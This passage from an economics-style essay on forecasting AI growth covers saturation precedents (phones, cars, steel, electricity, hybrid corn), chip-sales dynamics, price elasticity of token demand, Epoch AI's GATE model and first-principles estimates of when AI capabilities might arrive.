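The apparent shape of a growth curve also depends on its units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve that is exponential in minutes could have quite a different shape when plotted against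 difficulty. The choice of units matters less for compute, but it still matters, since capacity for agents' work has grown faster than H100e.

Estimates of growth rates are more robust than estimates of levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis handles uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

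#### A default when nobody knows the ceiling

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander accepted that all exponential growth ends but argued that it need not end just when someone analyses it. He suggested that a forecaster with no understanding of a trend's causes should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted a years has an a / (a + s) chance of lasting at least another s years. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, seven years earlier, it would have a 78% chance of lasting at least two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner.

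The same rule gives a rough estimate for AI compute, which depends on the trend's start date. If the current trend began in early 2024, it will be three years old at the end of 2026 and have a 43% chance of lasting until the end of 2030. If it began in 2019, the first year of Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's installed compute, the chance is 67%.

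## What happened in mature markets

Early data contain little information about where a growth curve will flatten, so critics of trend extrapolation often look for a ceiling in the history of other goods. Their argument has three premises:

1. The amount of a good per person stops rising once people have as much as they need.
2. AI is a good of this kind.
3. AI per person will get close to its ceiling soon enough to change the forecast.

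The first two premises imply only that AI per person will level off someday. A forecast for 2030 could still be right if that happens in 2045. The third premise therefore matters most to a forecaster, and it is much more plausible for some measures of AI per person than for others.

### Goods that levelled off

Mobile subscriptions fit the argument well. In 2014, the world had 6.8 billion subscriptions for 7.0 billion people, or 97 per 100 (Hilbert, *The bad news is that the digital access divide is here to stay*, 2016). Ten years later there were 112 per 100 people, and the total had been growing by only 1.1% a year, according to the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency (*The number of mobile broadband subscriptions is approaching the level of mobile-cellular subscriptions*, 2024). The network equipment maker Ericsson forecasts growth of about 2% a year, from 9.04 billion subscriptions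 in 2026 to 10.04 billion in 2032, and almost none in Western Europe (*Key figures*).

The number of subscriptions can level off at an average near one per person while some people still have no phone. Many people hold several subscriptions, and some subscriptions belong to connected devices, according to ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025).

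The newest phone service can also grow quickly while total subscriptions stay flat. 5G subscriptions grew 21% in 2026, mainly because people moved from older networks, according to Ericsson's *Mobile subscriptions outlook*. If 5G kept growing at that rate, it would have over 11 billion subscriptions by 2032, more than Ericsson expects for all mobile networks combined. A forecaster who extrapolates from one fast-growing chatbot could likewise mistake people switching from other chatbots for growth in total use.

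The level at which car ownership stops rising differs between countries. *Vehicle Ownership and Income Growth, Worldwide* (Dargay, Gately and Sommer, 2006) fitted a Gompertz curve relating vehicles per person to income instead of time, using data from 1960 to 2002 for 45 countries with three-quarters of the world's people. On this curve, ownership rises slowly in poor countries, quickly at middle incomes, and slowly again in rich countries. The ceiling depends on urbanisation and population density, presumably because people in dense cities can more easily manage without a car. The ceiling is uncertain even for a single country, and forecasters of private car ownership in China have used both 400 and 500 cars per 1,000 people.

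The world average for vehicle ownership can keep rising long after growth slows in rich countries. Dargay and colleagues projected that the number of vehicles would grow from about 800 million in 2002 to over 2 billion in 2030, which works out to a rise from about 127 to 235 per 1,000 people. The share in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would rise from 24% to 56%. Their fleet would grow almost sixfold, while the OECD's would grow by about 45%. AI use could likewise level off in the United States many years before the world average does.

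The total amount of steel in use per person has levelled off in some rich countries. *Patterns of iron use in societal evolution* (Müller, Wang and Duval) estimated the iron in buildings, vehicles and other products in six industrialised countries. The amount had reached a plateau of about 8 to 12 tonnes per person in the United States, France and Britain, but not yet in Japan, Canada or Australia. The world average was 2.7 tonnes. *Steel all over the world* (Pauliuk, Wang and Müller, 2013) found between 6 and 16 tonnes per person across the OECD, so a ceiling taken from one rich country could be badly wrong for another.

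It is also unclear whether Americans stopped adding steel because they had met their needs. Müller told Scientific American that the American figure had been stable since about 1980. The study does not show why, but Müller suspects that substitution was part of the reason. If people switched to other materials, their demand for what steel provides may have kept growing. Similarly, if AI models became efficient enough, H100e per person could level off while tokens per person kept rising.

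Electricity is probably the best precedent for the critics because, like compute, it has many uses. Electricity use per person in the United States rose for most of the twentieth century, reached a little over 13,000 kilowatt-hours a year in the 2000s, and then stopped growing for more than a decade, partly because lights and appliances became more efficient. Use per person of a general-purpose input can therefore level off too, though in this case it took about a century.

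These histories support the first premise fairly well, but they don't show where the ceiling for AI is, and they give little reason to expect AI to reach one by 2030. Even mobile phones took about three decades from the first commercial networks to reach roughly one subscription per person.

### More devices or better devices

The best evidence against the saturation argument comes from technologies whose numbers levelled off while their capacity kept growing. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by…*, separated the two using data for 1986 to 2007:

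growth in capacity = growth in number of devices × growth in hardware performance × growth from better compression

Compression software matters because it lets the same hardware store or send more information.

Storage is the clearest example. The number of storage devices, counting books and video cassettes as well as hard disks, levelled off at 22 or 23 per person in 2000, but total storage capacity grew 28% a year over the next seven years, or more than fivefold. Most of that gain came from the switch to digital formats, which compress information better. The average device's physical capacity fell because analogue video cassettes were disappearing.

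The table shows each technology's average yearly growth over the whole period. Performance combines hardware and compression, except for computing, where Hilbert had no adequate data on software.

| World capacity, 1986–2007 | Devices or subscriptions | Performance of each | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Two-way telecommunication | 8% | 18% | 28% |
| General-purpose computers | 8% | 49% | 61% |
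| Application-specific computers | 14% | 63% | 86% |

General-purpose computers include PCs, servers and phones. Application-specific ones are chips built into other machines, including the graphics processors from which Nvidia's AI chips descend. (The text of Hilbert's paper also gives 61% and 86% as growth in the number of computers, but its table shows that they are growth in capacity.)

Over 21 years, the number of general-purpose computers rose about fivefold, while their total computing capacity rose about 20,000-fold. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012) notes that this capacity grew ten times as fast as the world economy. Population growth makes little difference to the result, and general-purpose computing capacity per person doubled every 18 months (Hilbert and López, 2011).

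However, these figures measure what computers could do if they ran all the time, and people leave most of that capacity idle. Hilbert cites earlier work that found the average internet user used their full bandwidth for the equivalent of only nine minutes a day. Growth in installed capacity therefore doesn't prove that people wanted to use all of it.

Mobile data is better evidence, because Ericsson counts the data people actually use. It expects the average smartphone to use 46 gigabytes a month in 2032, up from 25 in 2026. In Western Europe, where subscriptions have almost stopped growing, monthly traffic would roughly double, from 13 to 27 exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Worldwide, traffic rose from just over 30 exabytes a month in the second quarter of 2019 to more than 220 seven years later, according to Ericsson's *Mobile network traffic Q2 2026*. That is growth of about 33% a year,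 while the number of subscriptions barely grew.

Annual growth in data traffic has slowed, though, from nearly 100% in 2018 to between 20% and 25% in 2024, according to *Mobile data traffic* (2025) by ComCom, the Swiss telecommunications regulator. Growth has held up since, and Ericsson put it at 22% for the year to the third quarter of 2026. Use per person can thus keep rising for years after ownership levels off, but much more slowly than during the early boom.

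### Which AI quantities resemble phones

The number of AI users is the quantity most like phone subscriptions. The share of people who use AI has a firm ceiling, and at recent growth rates that ceiling would noticeably lower a forecast for 2030. All three premises are plausible for the number of users.

Tokens are more like mobile data, because a person who already uses AI can always use more of it. If anything, tokens have more room to grow, because most of what an AI agent processes doesn't need a human reader. Video, which makes up about 75% of mobile traffic, is usually limited by the time people have to watch it. Cost may limit token use well before people run out of uses for tokens.

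Agents are harder to classify. Hilbert suggests a limit on how many devices one person can handle, and finds that fixed and mobile subscriptions together hit "an invisible wall" at two or three per person. If people have to supervise their agents, a similar limit may apply. But the limit for storage devices was above 20 per person, and few people could say how many they owned. Agents that work in the background could be far more numerous than agents that need frequent instructions.

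Compute stock most resembles installed computing capacity, but its recent growth has different sources. The increase in the number of devices accounted for only about a sixth of the growth in general-purpose computing between 1986 and 2007, on a logarithmic scale. In Dean's forecast for AI chips, higher production accounts for more than 60% of the growth, with production growing 1.65× a year and efficiency 1.35×. The history of computers is good evidence that chips can keep improving for decades, but much weaker evidence that companies will keep buying so many more of them.

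Even if companies stopped increasing their chip purchases, the stock of AI compute would grow quickly for a while. If chip production stayed at its 2025 level, when companies added about 13 million H100e, and each year's chips were 1.35 times as efficient as the last, additions from 2026 to 2030 would total about 175 million H100e. Together with the 15 million already running, that would be 0.02 H100e per person, about twelve times the level at the end of 2025 but an eighth of the 0.17 that would result from growth of 2.5× a year.

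Growth can also slow without reaching a ceiling, as mobile data suggest. Mobile data growth fell from nearly 100% to between 20% and 25% over six years, so each year's percentage growth was on average about 22% smaller than the last. If the AI compute stock grew 150% in 2026 (2.5×) and then slowed in the same way, it would still be growing by more than 50% a year in 2030. By then there would be about 0.05 H100e per person, less than a third of the constant-growth forecast. A forecaster who rejects a nearby ceiling can therefore still have good reason to expect fewer chips than the trend line gives.

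### Growth that resumed

Growth can resume after a plateau. Annual output of industrial robot arms was already approaching the hundreds of thousands in the 1990s, and the market then stayed flat for a long time. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, attributes renewed growth in the 2010s to the expansion of Chinese manufacturing. Output reached about 570,000 in 2025 and has been doubling roughly every eight years.

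Someone who fitted an S-curve during the plateau would probably have set the ceiling too low. Existing factories may well have had all the robots they wanted, but China built many new factories. Similarly, the number of tokens used in AI chats could level off and become a poor guide to total AI use if companies found new work for agents.

Wars have restarted growth much more suddenly. Denain and Rivière estimate that American and European production of artillery shells was roughly flat before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and then grew 1.7× a year. Needs can change, so a market that looks saturated may be saturated only under present conditions.

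Denain and Rivière also extrapolate current production trends for several newer kinds of robot to 2031, in what they call a naive calculation. The last column below assumes a population of 8.6 billion.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Total by 2031 | People per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months | 75 million | 115 |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months | 24 million | 360 |
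| Drone | 16 million | 33 months | 312 million | 28 |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 593 million | 15 |

The totals seem to include all robots made up to 2031, not just those made that year. With a doubling time of 42 months, manufacturers would make only about 110 million wheeled robots in 2031. Many older robots would have worn out by then, so the number in working order would be lower than the table's totals.

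The humanoid figure is the least reliable. It assumes twelve doublings in six years from a very small base, and most of today's buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, not for useful work. If production doubled every nine months instead of every six, output in 2031 would be about 4 million instead of 66 million. The current trend gives about 16 million in 2030, but Denain and Rivière themselves think exceeding 15 million a year by the end of 2030 would require things to go unusually well, even after a huge jump in demand.

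### What happens to sales

If the stock of AI chips levelled off, sales would fall, probably sharply, because most sales in a fast-growing market add to the stock rather than replace old chips.

Suppose every chip lasts L years and sales grow by a factor g each year. The chips sold in the latest year then make up this share of the stock:

share = (1 − 1/g) / (1 − 1/g^L)

If the stock of chips grows 2.5× a year and each chip lasts five years, a year's sales equal about 61% of the stock. As the annual growth factor, g, falls towards 1, that share approaches 1/L, where L is the chip's life in years, or 20% in this case. If the stock then stayed the same size, annual chip sales would eventually be two-thirds lower than during the boom.

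Sales would start falling well before the stock stopped growing. If companies bought as much compute as the year before, the stock would still grow about 1.6-fold. Any slower growth, even 1.5×, would therefore mean that sales had fallen.

Sales would fall much further at first if the stock suddenly stopped growing, because after years of fast growth few chips would be old enough to need replacing. The table shows sales as a percentage of the stock if growth of 2.5× a year stopped in this way. The middle column assumes that each chip lasts exactly five years, and the right-hand column assumes that a fifth of the stock fails every year, regardless of the chips' age.

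| Year | Exact five-year lives | A fifth fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of growth | 61% | 68% |
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 24% | 20% |
| 5 | 61% | 20% |

If every chip lasts exactly five years, sales nearly disappear and then recover as the chips bought during the boom wear out. Real chips fail at different ages, so actual sales would probably fall between the two columns. Owners may also replace working chips early because newer ones use less electricity, which would make the drop in sales smaller. With three-year lives, annual sales would settle at 33% of the stock instead of 20%.

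Slowing sales growth is therefore a useful warning that the stock may be nearing a ceiling. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, which would be impossible if the stock were already levelling off. But even falling sales would not prove that a ceiling was near, as the smartphone market shows.

*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more…* (Gangwar, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm IDC that smartphone sales will fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, the lowest since 2012. Those percentages imply sales of about 1.27 billion in 2025 and a two-year fall of about 25%. Yet Ericsson expects smartphone subscriptions to rise from 7.5 billion in 2025 to 7.74 billion in 2026 and to keep growing about 3% a year until 2032. Subscriptions can grow while sales fall because roughly four in five phones sold in 2026 will replace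 older ones, and people who delay replacing a phone can keep using the one they have.

Phone sales are falling because memory chips are scarce, not because demand is weak. Memory costs rose nearly 300% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and made up over 65% of the cost of parts in the cheapest phones, according to IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026). Sales of phones under $100 fell by almost 60%, while Apple and Samsung sold more phones than a year earlier. In August, IDC expected the market's total value to grow 6.3% in 2026 even though fewer phones would be sold.

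AI is largely responsible for the shortage. IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026) quotes Counterpoint, another research firm, as saying that chipmakers are prioritizing memory for AI and servers because it is more profitable. The decline continued in the third quarter, when smartphone shipments fell by a record 22%, and IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) forecasts no recovery before 2028.

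## The objection that trend lines leave out causes

Smartphone sales fell in 2026 because memory became expensive, and no chart of past smartphone sales could have warned a forecaster of that. Critics of trend extrapolation make a similar complaint about AI forecasts:

1. Past growth in AI use is the combined effect of several drivers, such as falling prices and more useful models.
2. Those drivers can change at any time, whatever the trend has been.
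3. A curve fitted to past use contains no information about when they will change.
4. Trend extrapolation therefore fails when a good forecast would be most valuable.

The three premises are hard to dispute. Suppose token use grows 10× a year because falling prices multiply it by 4 and better models multiply it by 2.5. If prices stopped falling, growth would drop to 2.5× a year, but a forecaster who looked only at total use would still predict 10×. The conclusion is less secure because it depends on how often drivers change abruptly and whether anyone can forecast them better than the trend itself.

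The cause of a trend can change quickly, as it did with token prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in early 2026. That is a 600-fold fall, or roughly threefold a year. It also finds a statistically significant break in May 2024, when competition replaced technical progress as the driver of the decline. A price war involving the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made prices fall faster.

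### Hybrid corn

In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) made the classic attempt to put causes into a growth curve. He asked why hybrid corn spread so much earlier and faster in some places than in others. It went from about 0.1% of American corn acreage in 1933 to 96% in 1960.

Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the hybrid share of corn acreage in each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts:

share = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

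Here K is the ceiling, b sets the speed and a sets the date. Rearranging the equation gives a straight line:

ln(share / (K − share)) = a + bt

Ordinary regression then gives a and b for any given ceiling K. Griliches found the ceiling by trial, plotting the data on special graph paper with different values of K until the points lay close to a line. He defined the start as the date when hybrids reached 10% of the ceiling.

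| State | Start | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Texas | 1944 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.8 | 80% |

Griliches reduced hundreds of observations to three numbers for each place, then looked for an economic cause of each. He explained the starting date by the profits available to seed companies. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and companies went first to regions with a lot of corn per acre of farmland, where selling seed was cheap.

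He explained the speed of adoption by the profits available to farmers. Hybrids raised yields by perhaps 15 to 20%, so they added more bushels per acre where yields were already high. Two measures, the yield before hybrids arrived and the corn acreage of the average farm, accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in speed between states. A state with twice the yield of another adopted hybrids about 1.6 times as fast, if the average farm in each grew the same area of corn. The same two measures accounted for 71% of the variation in ceilings between states. Where the average gain was small, some farmers had no reason to switch.

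A forecaster could use the same approach for AI. A curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, but the forecaster might estimate it from its causes, such as the share of tasks on which an agent costs less than a person. Programming could be the equivalent of Iowa, since it makes up half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). If agents save an accountant half as much as they save a programmer, their use in accounting should probably start later, grow more slowly and level off lower.

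However, Griliches was explaining differences between places after most of the growth had happened, which is easier than forecasting. He also tried to explain changes over time in Kansas districts from 1940 to 1954. A time trend alone accounted for about 90% of the variation, and profitability added only 1 to 4 percentage points. Griliches suspected that the previous year's profits were a poor measure of what farmers expected to earn. Even so, a forecaster in Kansas who used only the trend would have done almost as well as one who also used profits.

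Some of the close fit may come from how officials compiled the data. Instructions to the state statisticians who estimated hybrid acreage amounted to "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." Griliches read their correspondence and concluded that this had mattered little. But in the introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, Griliches (1998) recalled that he "was not entirely happy" with a curve in which adoption depended on time itself, and that he had tried a version in which it depended on the quality and price of the seed.

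#### A dispute about the cause

Economists still disagree about why farmers first adopted hybrids. Sutch (2008) argues in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* that hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936, when Iowa farmers were already adopting them. Hybrids did yield more, beating the older varieties by at least 1% in 164 of 166 comparisons in Iowa's field trials between 1926 and 1940. But higher yields did not guarantee higher profits, because farmers had to buy hybrid seed every year instead of saving their own.

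Sutch attributes the early adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. More farmers adopted hybrids after the droughts of 1934 and 1936, because one experimental hybrid survived dry weather unusually well. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, reviews an older version of this dispute and concludes that economic and social factors probably both mattered, although economic ones explained the differences between states fairly well.

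The two accounts would have led to different forecasts in 1935. A forecaster who followed Griliches would have studied yields and corn prices, while one who followed Sutch would have needed to predict a publicity campaign and a drought. Economists can disagree about the causes of a process decades after it ended, so a causal model of AI use could fit the data well and still be wrong about what would happen next.

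### Different causes of the same curve

The same is true of many other technologies. Geroski (2000), in *Models of technology diffusion*, reviews four kinds of explanation for the S-shaped spread of new technologies. In epidemic models, people adopt a technology when they learn about it, often from existing users. In probit models, people differ in their needs and abilities, so the technology becomes worthwhile for some before others. In density-dependence models, which come from population ecology, early adopters make a technology respectable, and competition eventually limits its spread. In information cascade models, people choose between rival versions of a technology by copying earlier buyers.

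These explanations can produce nearly the same curve and still disagree about what happens when a driver changes. Suppose AI's price halves every year and each company adopts it once the price falls below what it is worth to that company. If those values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, adoption could rise like this:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using AI | 10% | 19% | 31% | 45% | 60% | 74% |

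(The example assumes that the middle company would pay a tenth of the starting price, and that the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1.8 in natural logarithms.)

Griliches noted that this type of S-curve is almost indistinguishable from a logistic over the usual range of data, so an epidemic model would fit it well too. But if prices stopped falling after year 2, adoption would stay at 31% in the probit model, because no more companies would find AI worth buying. In an epidemic model it would keep rising, because companies would still be learning from one another.

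Over 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, so lack of awareness probably explains little of the remaining non-use in rich countries. The probit model therefore seems the better guide to chatbot adoption there. Agents are newer, and many companies may still not know what agents can do.

### What drives demand for AI

Price is only one factor in whether people use AI. Hall describes five attributes of a technology that the sociologist Everett Rogers found to influence adoption: its advantage over what it replaces, its fit with existing habits, its complexity, how easily people can try it, and how easily they can judge the results. For AI, these attributes suggest at least six drivers of adoption: usefulness on real tasks, price, reliability, the reorganisation of work, rules, and trust.

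Customers pay for usefulness. In late 2025, closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens although they cost six times as much as open ones on average (Nagle and Yue, 2025). But customers do not always choose the best model. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that programmers used models close to the frontier, while translation and role-play went mostly to much weaker ones.

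Customers' preferences among models can change within a year. Demirer and colleagues found that open models had been losing share since August 2025 and had never held as much as 30% of tokens for long. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted a further decline, but in the week of 9 November 2026 open models handled 73% of OpenRouter's tokens. They may have become good enough for more tasks, or customers may have become more careful about cost because agents use so many tokens.

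Reliability can matter more than a low price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, notes that many open models cost almost nothing but attract little use, sometimes because developers do not trust them enough to build them into products. Output is easier to trust when users can check it. A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but a company that asks for a five-year business plan may wait years to learn whether the advice was good.

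Reorganisation is slower. Sutch explains that hybrid corn reached its full potential only with synthetic fertiliser and with tractors, which let farmers plant rows too close together for a horse. Companies may similarly have to rewrite their procedures and retrain their staff before agents are much use. Hall points out that adopters can seldom recover such costs, which gives them a reason to wait when the benefits are uncertain. Rapid progress in AI gives them more reason to wait, because next year's agents may need a different setup. Because the costs are hard to recover, companies also seldom go back once they have made the change.

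Rules can stop adoption regardless of price. Griliches mentions states that used police powers to keep outside seed companies away from local growers. The most obvious AI example is mainland China, where neither OpenAI nor Google offers its chatbot.

No one has good time series for most of these drivers. Forecasters can look up the price of a token every day, but they have no comparable measure of trust or of how far companies have reorganised. Causal forecasts of AI use therefore tend to rely heavily on price.

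### How much use responds to price

Price elasticity is the percentage change in quantity demanded for a one per cent change in price. It is normally negative, because quantity rises when price falls, but economists often drop the minus sign. If the elasticity, written as a positive number ε, stays constant, dividing the price by 10 multiplies use by 10^ε and spending by 10^(ε − 1).

| Elasticity | Use after a tenfold price fall | Spending |
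|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |

A fixed budget gives an elasticity of exactly one. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. An engineer who always spends the full $300 will use five times as many tokens when the price falls by 80%.

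Whether elasticity is above or below one matters for forecasts of compute as well as revenue. Suppose tokens become ten times cheaper because each needs a tenth of the compute. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers would use 32 times as many tokens and providers would need 3.2 times as much compute. At 0.5, providers would need about two-thirds less compute. Economists call the first outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

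The best available estimate comes from Demirer and colleagues, who found short-run price elasticities of demand just above one and concluded that there was limited scope for the Jevons paradox. Their most credible method compared companies that sell access to the same model and measured how each company's share of tokens responded to daily price changes. *State of AI* reaches a similar conclusion, describing overall demand as inelastic, but finds some evidence of the paradox for a few very cheap, fast models, which people began using for many more tasks.

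A forecast for 2030 needs the long-run elasticity of the whole market, which neither study measured. When one seller cuts its price, much of its extra traffic comes from rival sellers, and OpenRouter can switch customers to a cheaper seller automatically, so the estimate is too high for the market as a whole. But daily price changes are too brief for anyone to design a new product around cheaper tokens, which makes the estimate too low for the long run. Demirer and colleagues also warn that they could not fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

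Growth in token use suggests that the average price per token is the wrong variable. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching a leading 2023 model had fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price customers paid per token had stayed roughly constant because they kept moving to better models. Token use grew many times over in the meantime, and an elasticity applied to that average would predict almost none of the growth. The price of a fixed level of performance would be a better variable. It has been falling about 13-fold a year, so an elasticity of 0.9 would produce tenfold growth in tokens. This match with observed growth proves little, however, because models were also becoming more useful, and either change could account for much of the growth.

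### Token demand and supply

Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison shows why extending trends separately can give impossible results. Token use was growing about 10× a year, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4× a year. If customers want ten times as many tokens from such a model and providers can supply only 3.4 times as many, demand has to fall by a factor of 2.9. Higher prices usually reduce it, but providers can also ration, as Anthropic did when it cut users' quotas at peak hours.

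Cutting demand by a factor of 2.9 requires the price to rise by a factor of 2.9^(1/ε), where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Spending then grows by a factor of 3.4 × 2.9^(1/ε).

| Elasticity | Yearly change in price | Yearly growth in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.7× | 29× |
| 1 | 2.9× | 10× |
| 1.5 | 2.1× | 7× |

In all three rows, spending grows faster than the leading developers' revenue, which has been rising about fivefold a year. Prices have probably not been the main thing keeping demand in line with supply so far, since smaller and more efficient models have helped providers serve the extra tokens. A shortage would then appear only if those efficiency gains slowed or customers insisted on large models.

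Epoch AI thinks a shortage is likely for agents, because their long inputs use so much capacity. It estimated that about 47% of the world's 30 million or so software engineers used AI daily in mid-2025, and that if all of those daily users consumed as much as employees at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply five times the higher figure if inputs were short, but only an eighth of it if inputs were very long. Even with short inputs, demand would catch up in about 18 months at the growth rates above.

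The result depends heavily on the demand trend. Google's API traffic grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If demand grew at that rate, the price would have to rise by only 35% a year at an elasticity of one. Epoch AI also stresses that it does not know what mix of large and small models handled the traffic in the data.

If there is a shortage of compute, Epoch AI expects the largest models to be used for the most valuable work, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller models that soon match today's best. Tokens per person could then keep growing quickly even as most people lost access to the largest models, and a trend line for tokens would not show that loss.

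### Replies to the objection

The most common reply is that a causal forecast also requires forecasts of the causes. Predicting token use in four years from price alone requires the future price and the elasticity of demand. Prices have fallen by a factor of 3 to 13 a year, depending on the measure, and the long-run elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. Over four years, the lowest values imply a 9-fold rise in use and the highest a nearly 5 million-fold rise. By contrast, forecasts for 2030 based on the published growth factors for compute differ by a factor of seven.

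That comparison is somewhat unfair, since it combines the extremes of both ranges and the compute trends have their own hidden uncertainty. But it shows that knowing the right cause helps little without good numbers for it. Forecasters usually get those numbers by extending another trend, as Dean did for chip efficiency.

Defenders of trend lines also point out that a long trend already includes many changes in its causes. Chip designers have run into one obstacle after another, and a growth rate measured over several decades reflects both the obstacles and the ways around them. Griliches found something similar in agriculture, where only the worst years of the Great Depression caused even a small visible change in the spread of tractors.

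This reply is much weaker for AI compute. The trend of 2.5× a year has lasted only since 2024, so it averages over very little. It also can't reflect the effects of events that haven't happened in that time, such as a long electricity shortage or a collapse in investor confidence.

Causes are most useful to a forecaster when they are easier to predict than the trend. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so their owners' plans help predict supply several years ahead. A law with a fixed starting date also gives forecasters advance notice. Trust and usefulness are harder to predict than token use itself, and a model that includes them may only move the guesswork into assumptions that readers are less likely to notice.

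### GATE, a forecast built from causes

The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model shows what a full causal forecast involves. Epoch AI published it with an interactive version in *GATE* (2025). In most compute projections the forecaster chooses a growth rate, but in GATE growth is a result of the model. It has three connected parts:

1. Investment in chips, factories and research produces "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms.
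2. Effective compute automates work. More compute for training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and more compute for inference increases the number of digital workers available to do them.
3. Automation raises economic output, part of which goes back into AI investment.

A fitted curve leaves out the feedback from economic output to investment. If AI makes the economy richer, more money is available for chips and growth can speed up. In GATE, growth can also slow because rapid construction is expensive, hardware efficiency has a limit, and tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest of the economy.

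A user of Epoch AI's model has to supply numbers for all of this, including how much compute would be enough to automate every task. Nobody has observed anything close to that, and Epoch AI bases this part of the model on theoretical work about AI capabilities. Someone extrapolating a trend needs a starting stock of compute and a growth factor, and can estimate both from chip sales.

GATE also simplifies investment decisions. An imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximize people's consumption over time, and in the basic version the planner knows the future perfectly. Real companies compete, misjudge demand and sometimes run out of credit. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how much compute is needed for automation, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment. Another setting makes the planner undervalue research whose benefits go to others.

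Epoch AI lists many other limitations. GATE leaves out the supply of training data and treats algorithmic progress as a single number. Its list of tasks is fixed, although new technologies usually create new work. Its simple treatment of demand ignores differences in what people want, so it would be of limited help in predicting how reliability or trust affects use.

GATE is better for comparing scenarios than for producing a single forecast of compute per person. A user can change one assumption, such as the cost of rapid construction, and see which results change. A fitted curve does not include such assumptions, so it cannot be used this way.

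### Reasoning from first principles

Some forecasters see the causes that trend lines leave out as a reason to expect more AI than the trend implies, although critics usually cite them as a reason to expect less. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that people who extrapolate from AI's present abilities tend to underestimate it, because most of its future value will come from tasks it cannot yet do.

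Erdil's main example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect 20% of tasks, and automation would be cost-effective for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Savings of about 15% on these tasks raise productivity on them by 17.6%, which gives a total gain of about 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a better version of existing language models, but he thinks it is a mistake to hold the list of tasks fixed for a decade. The computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 list of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics.

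Erdil proposes to start from the human brain instead. The brain shows that roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the data a person takes in over a lifetime, are enough for any mental task people can do. Developers already have that much compute and data for most tasks, so they lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

To estimate when developers will find a suitable algorithm, Erdil assumes the search will take between the compute they have used so far, which may be as much as 10³⁰ operations, and a physical limit of 10⁴⁵ on what evolution could have used. He treats the search as equally likely to succeed at each tenfold step in that range. If total compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the fifteen steps, which gives a 20% chance of success by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher, because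 developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The answer depends mostly on the assumed range. With an upper limit of 10⁴⁰ operations, the same method would give 30% before halving. First-principles reasoning can show that a trend line rests on too narrow a view of what AI will do, but this example gives only a very rough idea of when that will matter.

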